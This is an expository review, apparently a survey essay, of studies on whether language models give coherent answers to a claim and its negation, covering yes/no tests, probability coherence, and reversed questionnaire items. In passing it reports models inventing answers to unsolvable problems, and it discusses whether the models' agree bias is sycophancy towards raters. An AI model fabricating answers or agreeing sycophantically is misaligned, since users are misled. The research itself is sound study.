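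*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) argues that models tend to invent answers to impossible problems partly because existing tests consist mainly of solvable ones. The researchers used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, to make solvable competition problems unsolvable by adding contradictions, and kept only the altered problems that passed a check.

Reasoning at length doesn't always help with a defective problem. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) studied problems that leave out necessary information. In its sample responses, models without a reasoning mode quickly identified the gap, while reasoning models wrote very long answers and then gave a solution anyway. Problems with missing information, like those with contradictions, require the model to question what the user has told it.

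In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. A model is therefore correct when it agrees that a claim and its negation both follow from inconsistent premises.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a model that used this fact to diagnose a faulty problem. The researchers trained a small model to translate problems into formal logic and submit them to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true. Z3 reported that the premises were incompatible with a claim and also with its negation. The model inferred that the premises must be inconsistent, and confirmed this by submitting them alone. Before this training, the model spent ten turns on a problem with twelve facts and twelve rules, rewriting its code and repeating the same kinds of error. The researchers give two examples of the trained model making this inference, which is too few to show how reliably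 it does so.

### Models that contradict their own writing

Models also produce contradictions themselves, as Mündler and colleagues documented in 2023 for ChatGPT and other early chatbots. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts a model's final answer as contradictory only if it contains two claims about the same thing that cannot both be true under the same conditions, and the model withdraws neither. An answer in which the model derives x = 3, checks it and then ends with x = 5 meets this definition.

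Long stories give a model many chances to contradict itself. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. In one story, a patient's name is Michael Johnson in a hospital file but Robert Wilson on the patient's identification card. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Average length in words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
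|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| MiniMax M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each made about one error in every eleven stories, but GPT-4o's stories were only about a seventh as long.

These figures are only approximate counts of contradictions, because they also include changes of tone, abandoned parts of the plot and anachronisms such as an iPhone in Victorian London. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, identified the errors, and it probably missed some because models are bad at finding contradictions within a document. Li and colleagues had it extract suspicious passages first and then compare them in pairs, which should have made the task easier.

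Errors rose roughly in proportion to story length, so models showed no clear sign of becoming less consistent per word as they wrote more. Errors were more common in passages where the model's next-word predictions were less certain. This would make sense if the model had failed to retrieve an earlier detail, such as a patient's name, and gave several alternatives similar probabilities.

### One conversation or two

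If someone asks about a statement in one conversation and its negation in another, the model can't compare the two, so its answers will be consistent only if it reaches compatible conclusions from each prompt separately. Being good at detecting contradictions therefore doesn't guarantee consistent answers. For example, *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) found that when a small Qwen model was asked about claims and their opposites separately, the probabilities it gave for each pair added up to 1.18 on average, rather than 1.

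The best way to measure the difference is to ask about the same pairs both together and separately. Two studies have done this with probabilities. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, for pairs of probabilities that should add up to 1, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a die and the probability of rolling any other number. The totals were off by an average of 0.14 when they asked the questions separately, but by effectively zero when they put both in one prompt. The answers were also more accurate in one prompt. However, they let the model reason only when it saw both questions, so the improvement may have come partly from the reasoning.

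Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the reasoning settings the same. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, for the probabilities of 14 events concerning a stock's return on the next day. To measure incoherence, they calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning against the model's probabilities. This guaranteed win was about 0.2 cents per dollar staked when they asked about each event in a separate session. It fell when they asked about each event together with its complement, and almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 at once. Pairing events that were not complements made the forecasts less coherent, so the improvement from pairing an event depended on including its complement, not just any second event.

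No study appears to have made the same comparison with yes-or-no answers to a statement and its negation. The results might differ, because a model that gives an event a probability of 0.7 can easily subtract that from 1 to get the probability that it won't happen. Asking both questions in one conversation would also add a new influence, because the model's first answer would be part of its input for the second.

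*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this influence in 22 open models. Armstrong inserted either "yes" or "no" as the model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a different question about chess. Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the inserted answer made the model more likely to repeat that answer for some pairs and to give the opposite one for others. Armstrong did not test negation pairs, so the direction of the effect for them is unclear. But a model that answers "yes" and then "no" within one conversation may be responding to its own first answer. Testing whether it would also be consistent with two different users requires asking the questions in separate conversations.

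## The same factual question asked in both forms

The most direct evidence on double agreement comes from studies that take a question with a known answer, ask it and its negation in separate conversations, and require a "yes" or "no" each time. In these tests, many models accept both forms, others reject both, and some do either depending on the wording. Numerical probabilities are sometimes more coherent than yes-or-no answers.

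### "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?"

Braun tested five models on nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. All the texts were legal, though some tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is a definition, are really about language. In one task, the model had to decide whether a clause in a contract was valid or void. Braun asked each question in five ways:

- "What kind of clause is this?", with the options "Valid" and "Void"
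- "Is this clause valid?"
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

"Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" form a negation pair in which "disagree" replaces "not agree". The table shows the results for the 3,394 English questions. If a model answers "yes" to 67% of the "agree" questions and 59% of the "disagree" questions, the two shares add up to 126%, so it must have answered "yes" to both versions of at least 26% of the questions.

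| Model | Chose the first option ("Valid") when asked neutrally | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | "Yes" to both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 0% |

Braun concludes that models answering in English lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses disagreement or agreement, but the comparison behind this conclusion is fair for only one of the two questions. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option ("Void") when asked neutrally. This works for "Do you agree?", where "no" means "Void". But "no" to "Do you disagree?" means that the clause is valid, so those answers should be compared with the number of times the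 model chose the first option ("Valid"). Every model answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" less often than it chose "Valid". Llama 3.1 8B, for example, chose "Valid" 2,915 times but answered "no" only 1,390 times.

A tendency to reject the statement explains the English counts better than a tendency to say "no". All five models rejected the statement more often under each wording than under the neutral question, even though rejecting it meant saying "no" to one wording and "yes" to the other. The neutral question may exaggerate this shift because it always listed "Valid" first, so a model that tends to pick the first option would have accepted the statement more often for that reason alone. But the double agreement in the last column doesn't depend on the neutral question.

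Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. By the same arithmetic, all five models sometimes answered "yes" to both questions in Polish, from at least 7% of the time for Gemma to at least 62% for Llama 3.3 70B. In German, Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to both at least 34% of the time, while Mistral answered "no" to both at least 15% of the time.

In English, every model answered "yes" more often to "Don't you agree?" than to "Do you agree?", by 4 to 8 percentage points, as expected if the models treated the negative question as a cue to agree. But Braun tried only one prompt for each wording, so other phrasings of the same five questions could give different results.

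### Preferring a word or preferring a verdict

*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) had already found that models favoured "no" on harder questions, using existing reasoning problems turned into yes-or-no questions. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model asked whether 1 + 1 = 2 might answer "no" either because it gets the sum wrong or because it is biased towards the word "no". To separate these causes, the study compares answers to the same question in yes-or-no and multiple-choice formats. A bias towards the word should show up more strongly in the yes-or-no format.

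*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) reports evidence that models prefer both negative verdicts and the word "no". Lu and colleagues had five models simulate various survey respondents and judge whether each of 213 news headlines was positive or negative. On a six-point scale, the models placed 39.9% of the headlines on the positive side. When they had to answer K or L, they called only 24.6% positive, even though the letters' meanings were swapped in half the trials. Neither letter stands for the word "no", so this shift shows a preference for the negative verdict.

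Lu and colleagues then asked the question in two opposite forms. The models answered "no" to "Is this headline positive?" about 77% of the time and "no" to "Is this headline negative?" about 59% of the time, so they must have answered "no" to both for at least 36% of the headlines. Those answers contradict each other because the prompt stated what each answer meant, and "no" to the second question meant "positive". In ordinary conversation, answering "no" to both would be reasonable for a neutral headline.

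### The competence floor

Overall accuracy can hide a lean of this kind. If "yes" is right for half the questions, a model that always says "yes" scores 50%, and it scores more if "yes" is right more often. Hasan and colleagues, who asked 29 models whether conclusions about people like Savir followed from a premise, therefore report a competence floor:

floor = the lower of (accuracy where "yes" is right, accuracy where "no" is right)

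The floor is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, 0.5 for one that guesses at random, and 1 for a perfect model. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 0.5, and the best reached 0.675.

The table shows seven of the models. The second lower bound uses only questions without a negation. The last column gives the smallest possible share of pairs in which the model accepted both members or rejected both, counting only conclusions that follow from the premise.

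| Model | Overall accuracy | Floor | Floor without negated questions | Accepted or rejected both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | 0.675 | 0.977 | accepted 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1% | 0.642 | 0.648 | accepted 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | 0.570 | 0.870 | accepted 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.6% | 0.455 | 0.671 | rejected 4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.5% | 0.377 | 0.472 | rejected 34% |
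| Granite 3.2 8B | 60.7% | 0.287 | 0.406 | rejected 46% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53.7% | 0.133 | 0.101 | accepted 80% |

Granite 3.2 8B, a small IBM model, and Qwen3 14B have higher overall accuracy than Gemma 3 1B, but all three have low floors. Wrong answers from Granite and Qwen3 14B are usually "no", while those from Gemma 3 1B are usually "yes".

The floor underrates some of the best models because it includes the debatable questions about whether an unsupported conclusion is false. Without the negated questions, Gemma 4 31B rises from 0.675 to 0.977 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.570 to 0.870.

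Leaving out the negated questions makes little difference for most of the other models. Ten models exceed 0.5 without them, compared with nine when they are included, and the two versions of the floor rank the models similarly (a correlation of 0.90). Gemma 3 1B answered 97% of the plain questions correctly when the answer was "yes" but only 10% when it was "no". These questions contain no negation, so a failure to process "not" can't explain the errors. When such a model agrees with both a claim and its denial, it is saying "yes" to the negated question as it does to most others.

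Small changes in content also changed the answers, even when no negation was involved. If Savir will probably come and Ashwin will probably come, it doesn't follow that both will probably come, just as two events that each have a 60% chance can have a lower chance of happening together. Qwen3 14B rejected this inference every time. When the premises described one person doing two things (Savir will probably attend and will probably give a presentation), it rejected the same inference only 4% of the time.

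### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan and colleagues tested each model on 2,400 pairs of questions, one worded "Is it not correct that...?" and the other "Is it incorrect that...?", where the negation is a prefix. Read literally, both wordings have the same right answer, but the models did worse on average with the first. The gap for individual models was as large as 64 percentage points.

| Model | Correct with a prefix | Correct with "not" | "Yes" with a prefix | "Yes" with "not" |
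|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

Twenty-five of the 29 models did better with the prefix. The gap was especially wide for some of the strongest models, whereas a simple lack of skill should produce a wider gap in weaker models.

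Gemma 4 12B's score of 13.7% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it must have been answering some question systematically. It got roughly 90% of the plain questions right, so giving the same answers to the versions with "not" would have produced a similar score, about 10%. The model may have missed the "not", or it may have taken "Is it not correct that...?" as a request for confirmation, to which "yes" means "yes, it is correct". Hasan and colleagues kept only the first word of each answer, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The first seems less likely for a model that handles "incorrect" well, but "incorrect" could be easier to process than "not".

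The request-for-confirmation reading doesn't explain everything. "Is it not probable that Savir will be at the party?" also sounds like a request for confirmation, yet the models together got 56.5% of those questions right, about the same as with "Is it incorrect that...?", and only 29.2% right with "Does it not follow that...?" Hasan and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty with "not" when it is inside a phrase about whether something follows, rather than with the word itself.

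This wording also accounts for some of the double agreement among the best models. "Does it not follow that...?" makes up a fifth of the negated questions. Gemma 4 31B got only half of its "follow" questions right, counting both plain and negated ones, so it probably got nearly all the negated ones wrong. Those errors alone could produce most of the 22% of pairs in which it answered "yes" to both questions. A user who heard "yes" to "Does it not follow?" would probably not think the model had contradicted itself.

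### Two hundred and thirty-five claims about grammar

The questions about Savir supply all the information needed to answer them. In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, Catalán Gris and Gerdes tested a model's own knowledge instead. They took 235 claims from articles on syntax and used a program to insert a negation into each. One claim was that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, take a subject in the absolutive case. The negated version was that intransitive verbs in Warlpiri do not take an absolutive subject. They then asked GPT-5.2 whether each sentence was true or false.

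GPT-5.2 accepted 51.5% of the true claims and rejected 89.0% of the negated ones. It must therefore have rejected both claims in at least 37.5% of the pairs (88 of the 235) and accepted both in at most 11%. This means it rejected both at least three times as often as it accepted both.

Some of these pairs are contraries, which means both sentences can be false. Both sentences about Warlpiri would be false if only some intransitive verbs took an absolutive subject. A model that believed this could reject both without contradicting itself, although it would be wrong about Warlpiri if the article is right. The claims also depend on theories that linguists dispute.

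Catalán Gris and Gerdes think that GPT-5.2 was cautious rather than ignorant. The prompt allowed only "true" or "false", so the model had to pick one even when it was unsure, and it seems to have picked "false". When they showed it both sentences and asked which was more accurate, it chose the true one 77% of the time if that came first and 73% of the time if it came second. Most of this success does not require knowledge beyond what its separate answers showed. If GPT-5.2 had followed those answers and guessed at random whenever they were the same, it would have chosen correctly about 70% of the time, so the comparison adds only about five percentage points.

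How the claims were presented mattered more. In another version of the test, the false sentences were contradictions that mostly avoided words like "not", such as a claim that Warlpiri verbs take an ergative subject. GPT-5.2 accepted 52.0% of the true claims when it judged each sentence alone and 68.5% when it judged lists of ten. The minimum rate at which it rejected both a claim and its contradiction fell from 40% to 12%.

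### An earlier measure, negation invariance

Asking a model to compare two items offers another way to test it with negation. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, asked models to compare summaries by coherence, documents by relevance and events by their order in time. They then asked for the same comparison with the relation reversed. Their score, negation invariance, is the share of comparisons in which the model also reversed its answer. In their notation, F is the model's choice between two items, F* is its choice when the prompt states the negated relation, and the score counts how often

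F*(x, y) = ¬F(x, y)

over all ordered pairs of different items. A score of 100% means that the model always reversed its answer, and random guessing would give 50%.

DeepSeek-V2, the most consistent of the ten models, scored 84.9% on summaries and 91.1% on events. Llama 3 8B scored 48.9% on summaries, no better than guessing, and 63.3% on events. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised Llama 3 8B's score on summaries to 61.2% but lowered Llama 2 13B's from 84.0% to 40.3%.

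A low score doesn't identify the cause of the failure, because a model that always picks the first item gets 0%, and so does a model that always ignores the reversal. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of order separately by swapping the items. When they trained Llama 3 8B on cleaned-up comparisons, it became much less sensitive to order, but its negation invariance stayed at about 61%, so consistency in one respect evidently doesn't make a model consistent under negation. Its negation invariance rose to 88% only after they added comparisons with the relation reversed.

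### What an incoherent forecast costs

Probabilities allow a finer measure because they show how far apart two answers are. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* expresses this gap as an amount of money. The method works before anyone knows the outcome, which also makes such checks attractive for overseeing AI systems. Suppose a model is asked separately about an event and its negation, and gives them probabilities F(P) and F(not P). The study treats these as the opening prices in a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to p gains log p − log q dollars if the event happens, and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) dollars if it doesn't, where log is the natural logarithm.

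The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, so that they sum to one. If P happens, the total gain is

2 log p − log F(P) − log(1 − F(not P))

and if P doesn't happen, it is

2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − F(P)) − log F(not P)

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed gain is greatest where the two are equal. Setting them equal and solving for p gives the arbitraged probability:

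p = √(F(P)(1 − F(not P))) / [ √(F(P)(1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) F(not P)) ]

Putting this p back into either expression gives the guaranteed gain, which the study calls the violation:

V = −2 log[ √(F(P)(1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) F(not P)) ]

If a model assigns probability 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, the first square root is √(0.7 × 0.5) = √0.35 ≈ 0.592, and the second is √(0.3 × 0.5) = √0.15 ≈ 0.387. They sum to about 0.979, so p ≈ 0.592 / 0.979 ≈ 0.60, and V ≈ −2 log 0.979 ≈ 0.043. The trader gains about 4.3 cents whether or not the event happens.

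The model's first answer gives the event a probability of 0.7, while its second implies 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The formula for the arbitraged probability averages the two on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p), which here gives almost the same result as an ordinary average.

A forecaster fails the check if V is at least 0.01, which is roughly the violation when it gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting websites and on 52% of pairs based on news articles. So asking a model for probabilities and letting it reason doesn't guarantee coherent answers.

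But negation may have had little to do with these failures. The study also asked o1-mini for the probability of the same event in two wordings, neither of which negated the other. It scored these pairs with the same formula, using the second forecast in place of 1 − F(not P). o1-mini failed on 56% and 53% of them, almost exactly as often as on the negation pairs. If a model's forecast shifts whenever the wording does, its forecasts for an event and its negation will seldom sum to one, even if the model understands "not" perfectly.

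### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, report far more coherent probabilities from GPT-5. They reused the 78 questions from an experiment run shortly before the 2020 presidential election, in which Americans estimated how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states. GPT-5 answered all 78 in each of 553 sessions, playing a participant of a given age, sex, education and home state. The probabilities that Trump and Biden would win a state should sum to one. People missed this total by 0.248 on average, and GPT-5 by 0.00004. Since GPT-5 answered in whole percentages, this is about seven errors of one percentage point in 1,659 pairs.

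The result is weak evidence about negation, because the questions did not contain the word "not". They asked about Trump winning Ohio and Biden winning Ohio, so the model had to know that one outcome practically excludes the other. GPT-5 could also see its earlier answers, because Imannezhad and colleagues kept the seven most recent questions and answers in the prompt to imitate human memory. The six questions about single states came first, in random order, so when GPT-5 estimated the second candidate's chances in Ohio, its estimate for the first was still in the prompt, and it only had to subtract that number from 100.

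Subtraction may not explain all of GPT-5's coherence. Two states can split between the candidates in four ways, and the probabilities of these outcomes should also sum to one. GPT-5's totals were off by 0.001 on average, compared with 1.25 for people, although the model may no longer have been able to see all the relevant answers. Knowing the election result does not seem to explain this accuracy either, since GPT-5's totals were just as accurate when 100 of the simulated participants answered about the 2028 election. GPT-5 was less reliable when the events were related in a more complicated way. In 18.8% of the relevant judgements, it rated a combination of two events as more likely than one of those events alone, which cannot be true.

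Comparing the results for GPT-5 and o1-mini therefore doesn't show that numerical forecasts became coherent between 2024 and 2025, because GPT-5 was not only newer but also had an easier task. GPT-5's results also don't conflict with the failures that Hasan and colleagues found in yes-or-no answers, since GPT-5 used its default level of reasoning and Hasan and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could.

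### Why numbers may be more coherent than "yes" or "no"

A model with coherent probabilities can still give inconsistent yes-or-no answers. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a claim and 0.4 to the claim's negation. It will reject both if it answers "yes" only when a probability is above 0.7, and accept both if it answers "yes" to anything above 0.3. Its answers will be consistent for all claims only if the threshold is 0.5.

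Models do seem to use a threshold other than 0.5. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the same five models 210 statements of opinion, such as that abortion should be legal. When the models answered on a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the answers were supportive. Support fell to 60.7% when they had to answer "yes" or "no". When they had to answer 1 or 0, it fell to 65.7% if 1 meant support and 58.7% if 0 meant support. The models must have opposed some statements that they had rated above the middle of the scale. A high threshold for "yes" would also explain why GPT-5.2 rejected so many pairs of claims about grammar.

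Yes-or-no answers can hide incoherence as well as create it. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation is incoherent, because the two sum to 1.3 instead of 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, its answers would be "yes" to the claim and "no" to the negation, which are consistent.

The model also has to turn its judgement into the right word, and that step can fail. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer test questions and then judge whether those answers were correct. They measured how well the judgements separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored about 0.79 when asked "Is the proposed answer correct?" and 0.665 when asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" The score was even lower, 0.617, when the question contained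 no negation but the instructions said to answer "no" if the proposed answer was correct.

So having to answer "no" about something they judged correct was enough to make the models give wrong answers. Jang and colleagues could still predict from the models' activations whether the answers were right, with scores of 0.802 for the negated question and 0.781 for the reversed instructions. The activations apparently contained information that the models failed to use in their answers. The models were fairly small, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger ones may use this information more reliably.

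Answering with a number from 0 to 100 avoids the threshold, and "80" has no everyday meaning that conflicts with the instructions, as "no" does when it stands for "correct". But the model must still work out whether a high number means the claim is likely or its negation is. None of these studies asked one model for both numbers and yes-or-no answers on the same negation pairs, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

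### Which answer models prefer

The preferred answer varies even among closely related models. Of the 29 models that Hasan and colleagues tested, 15 leaned towards "yes" overall and 14 towards "no". Qwen3 0.6B was among those that leaned most strongly towards "yes", while Qwen3 4B leaned strongly towards "no". When the conclusion clearly followed, about 20 of the models accepted both members of a pair more often than they rejected both, and about eight did the reverse.

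Whether a model leans towards "yes" or "no" also depends on the question. When the premise was that something would probably happen and the conclusion was that it might, 28 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes". On the two hardest kinds of inference, the models split almost evenly. Hasan and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on its preferred answer when the content gives it little guidance. Wording can also reverse a model's lean on the same content. Gemma 4 12B said "yes" to 10% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and to 76% of those with "not correct" or "not valid".

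A test that counts only double agreement will therefore miss some incoherent models. Granite 3.2 8B accepted both members of at most 14% of the pairs whose conclusions followed, but rejected both members of at least 46%. Averaging the leans of several models is also misleading, because leans toward "yes" and "no" cancel out. The 29 models' leans average close to zero, although most of the models clearly preferred one answer.

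## Questionnaires with reversed statements

Experimenters can check a claim about grammar against the facts, but they cannot look up the right answer to "I worry about things", least of all for a language model. Researchers nevertheless give models personality questionnaires, either to describe the models' character or to use them in place of human survey respondents. These questionnaires often mix statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool", which allows researchers to check for double agreement. Both statements measure neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions, but agreeing with the second lowers the score. People who agree strongly with one kind of statement tend to disagree with the other, whereas the language models that agree most with the first kind also tend to agree most with the second.

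### Why questionnaires include opposites

In 1932 the psychologist Rensis Likert, after whom the usual agree–disagree scale is named, recommended that half of a questionnaire's statements describe the opposite of what it measures. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (Elek, Cígler and colleagues, 2025) explains that this separates people who answer honestly from those who agree with anything. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the researcher flips the answers to reversed statements, so that 5 becomes 1. Someone who answers 5 to every statement in a balanced neuroticism questionnaire then scores 3, the midpoint, instead of appearing extremely neurotic.

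A statement can be reversed with a negation ("I am not tall") or an antonym ("I am short"). Elek and colleagues point out that antonyms are often only contraries, meaning that both can be false, so a person of average height can reject both "I am tall" and "I am short". Personality statements are even less strictly opposed, since someone can worry a great deal and still keep their cool. One pair of answers therefore proves little, so researchers average over many statements and compare the result with people's answers.

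People sometimes contradict themselves on questionnaires. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, studied 700 patients who had answered ten statements about fatigue and ten about fitness. On the pairs closest in content, such as "I feel fit" and "I tire easily", between 2% and 10% of the patients gave answers that conflicted by at least three points. Agreeing with both statements can come from acquiescence, inattention or confusion. Van Sonderen and colleagues concluded that reversed statements cause more mistakes than they prevent, but without them, researchers can't distinguish a person who agrees with everything from one who is very tired.

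### Agreeing to be introverted and extraverted

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues published the first clear account of models failing this check, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). They gave a 50-item personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people. The models often agreed with opposite statements, such as descriptions of an introvert and an extravert.

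Sühr and colleagues flipped the scores on reversed statements, so that 5 became 1, and defined agree bias as the average score on forward statements minus the average flipped score. A program that always agreed strongly would score 5 − 1 = 4. People averaged about zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. The other two models were far outside the usual human range.

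All three models tended to agree with statements, and all had been trained on human ratings of their replies. Sühr and colleagues suggested that the raters might have preferred models that agreed with them, which would make the bias a form of sycophancy. A later study with many more models makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as the result of a trait, a bias and noise:

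x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's position on the trait. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward statement and −1 for a reversed one. The bias, b, is positive for a respondent who leans towards agreement and negative for one who leans towards disagreement. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of statement in opposite directions, while the bias pushes both the same way. Averaging over many statements removes most of the noise, which leaves

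forward mean = θ + b

reversed mean = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

θ = m + (forward mean − reversed mean) / 2

b = (forward mean + reversed mean) / 2 − m

Suppose a model's answers to statements about worrying average 4.2 on a five-point scale, and its answers to statements about staying calm average 3.4 before flipping. The midpoint is 3, so the trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4 and the bias is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = +0.8. Without the bias, the averages would have been 3.4 and 2.6.

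A researcher who used only the forward statements would score this model 4.2 on neuroticism and call it anxious, while one who used only the reversed statements would flip 3.4 to 2.6 and call it fairly calm. The gap between the two scores, 1.6, is twice the bias b. Sühr and colleagues call this gap agree bias, so their figures correspond to a b of 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two models.

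The calculation assumes that the bias affects forward and reversed statements equally. *Measuring single constructs by single items* points out that this is unlikely to be exactly true, so balanced statements measure indiscriminate agreement only roughly.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item questionnaire to 46 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 proprietary ones, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. They presented each statement in a new conversation and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. The questionnaire covers the Big Five personality traits, and 40% to 60% of the statements for each trait are reversed.

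Their main test correlates the forward means with the reversed means across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reversed means, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without models that never varied their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
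| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Five models gave the same number in answer to every statement. Leaving them out weakens the correlations but doesn't change their sign.

If the correlation is ρ, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents. For neuroticism, this gives (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% among models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% among people. Across the five traits, the share was 81–90% among models and 9–16% among people.

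These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one answer is bias. If post-training had made every model equally calm and agreeable, even small biases would account for most of the differences, because the traits themselves would hardly vary. But the trait estimates should then lie well away from the midpoint, and the models clustered near it on all five traits.

More capable models had less bias. Among the open models, the size of the bias correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count (between −0.14 and −0.25), and none of the correlations was significant. Proprietary models had less bias than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

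Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with the average person, to remove the noise in individual answers. Across the personality and risk questionnaires, the average size of the bias was 0.09 for this average person, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between models and people, because averaging people's answers also cancels real biases that run in opposite directions.

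### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

Psychologists usually call a questionnaire reliable if answers to its statements rise and fall together. A bias can produce that pattern even if there is no underlying trait. To see how often this happens, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, some of them questionnaires and others choices between gambles. Some of the 29 measures had no reversed items, while others had half their items reversed.

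Among models, consistency depended almost entirely on the proportion of reversed items (a correlation of −0.95, against −0.41 in people). On measures with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability coefficient, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, consistency fell to about zero, and alpha was sometimes negative. The pattern held in ten versions of the procedure, which varied whether the models saw earlier items, how the researchers read their answers and the order of the options.

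Choices between gambles have the same problem as questionnaires. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that prefers B regardless of its content appears to seek risk. A balanced test lists the risky gamble as option A in half the problems, and in those the same model appears to avoid risk.

Reversed statements also have to be scored correctly. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared models with 263 Lithuanian employees on 68 survey items, 13 of them reversed. An earlier version of the study had not flipped the models' answers to those 13 items, and correcting this changed the ranking of the models.

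### What the bias rules out

Reversed statements often contain a negation, so a model that missed the word "not" would agree with both kinds of statement and appear to have a response bias. Meyer and colleagues checked this by recalculating the correlations using only reversed statements without a negation. The correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, and all remained clearly positive. The models still tended to give similar answers to "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", neither of which contains a negation.

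Negation blindness therefore cannot explain this form of double agreement, although the comprehension tests suggest that models do misread "not" in other tasks. Failing to recognise "I keep my cool" as the opposite of worrying would not explain it either, because the models' answers to the two kinds of statement would then be unrelated, with a correlation near zero. A strong positive correlation requires something that pushes both answers in the same direction.

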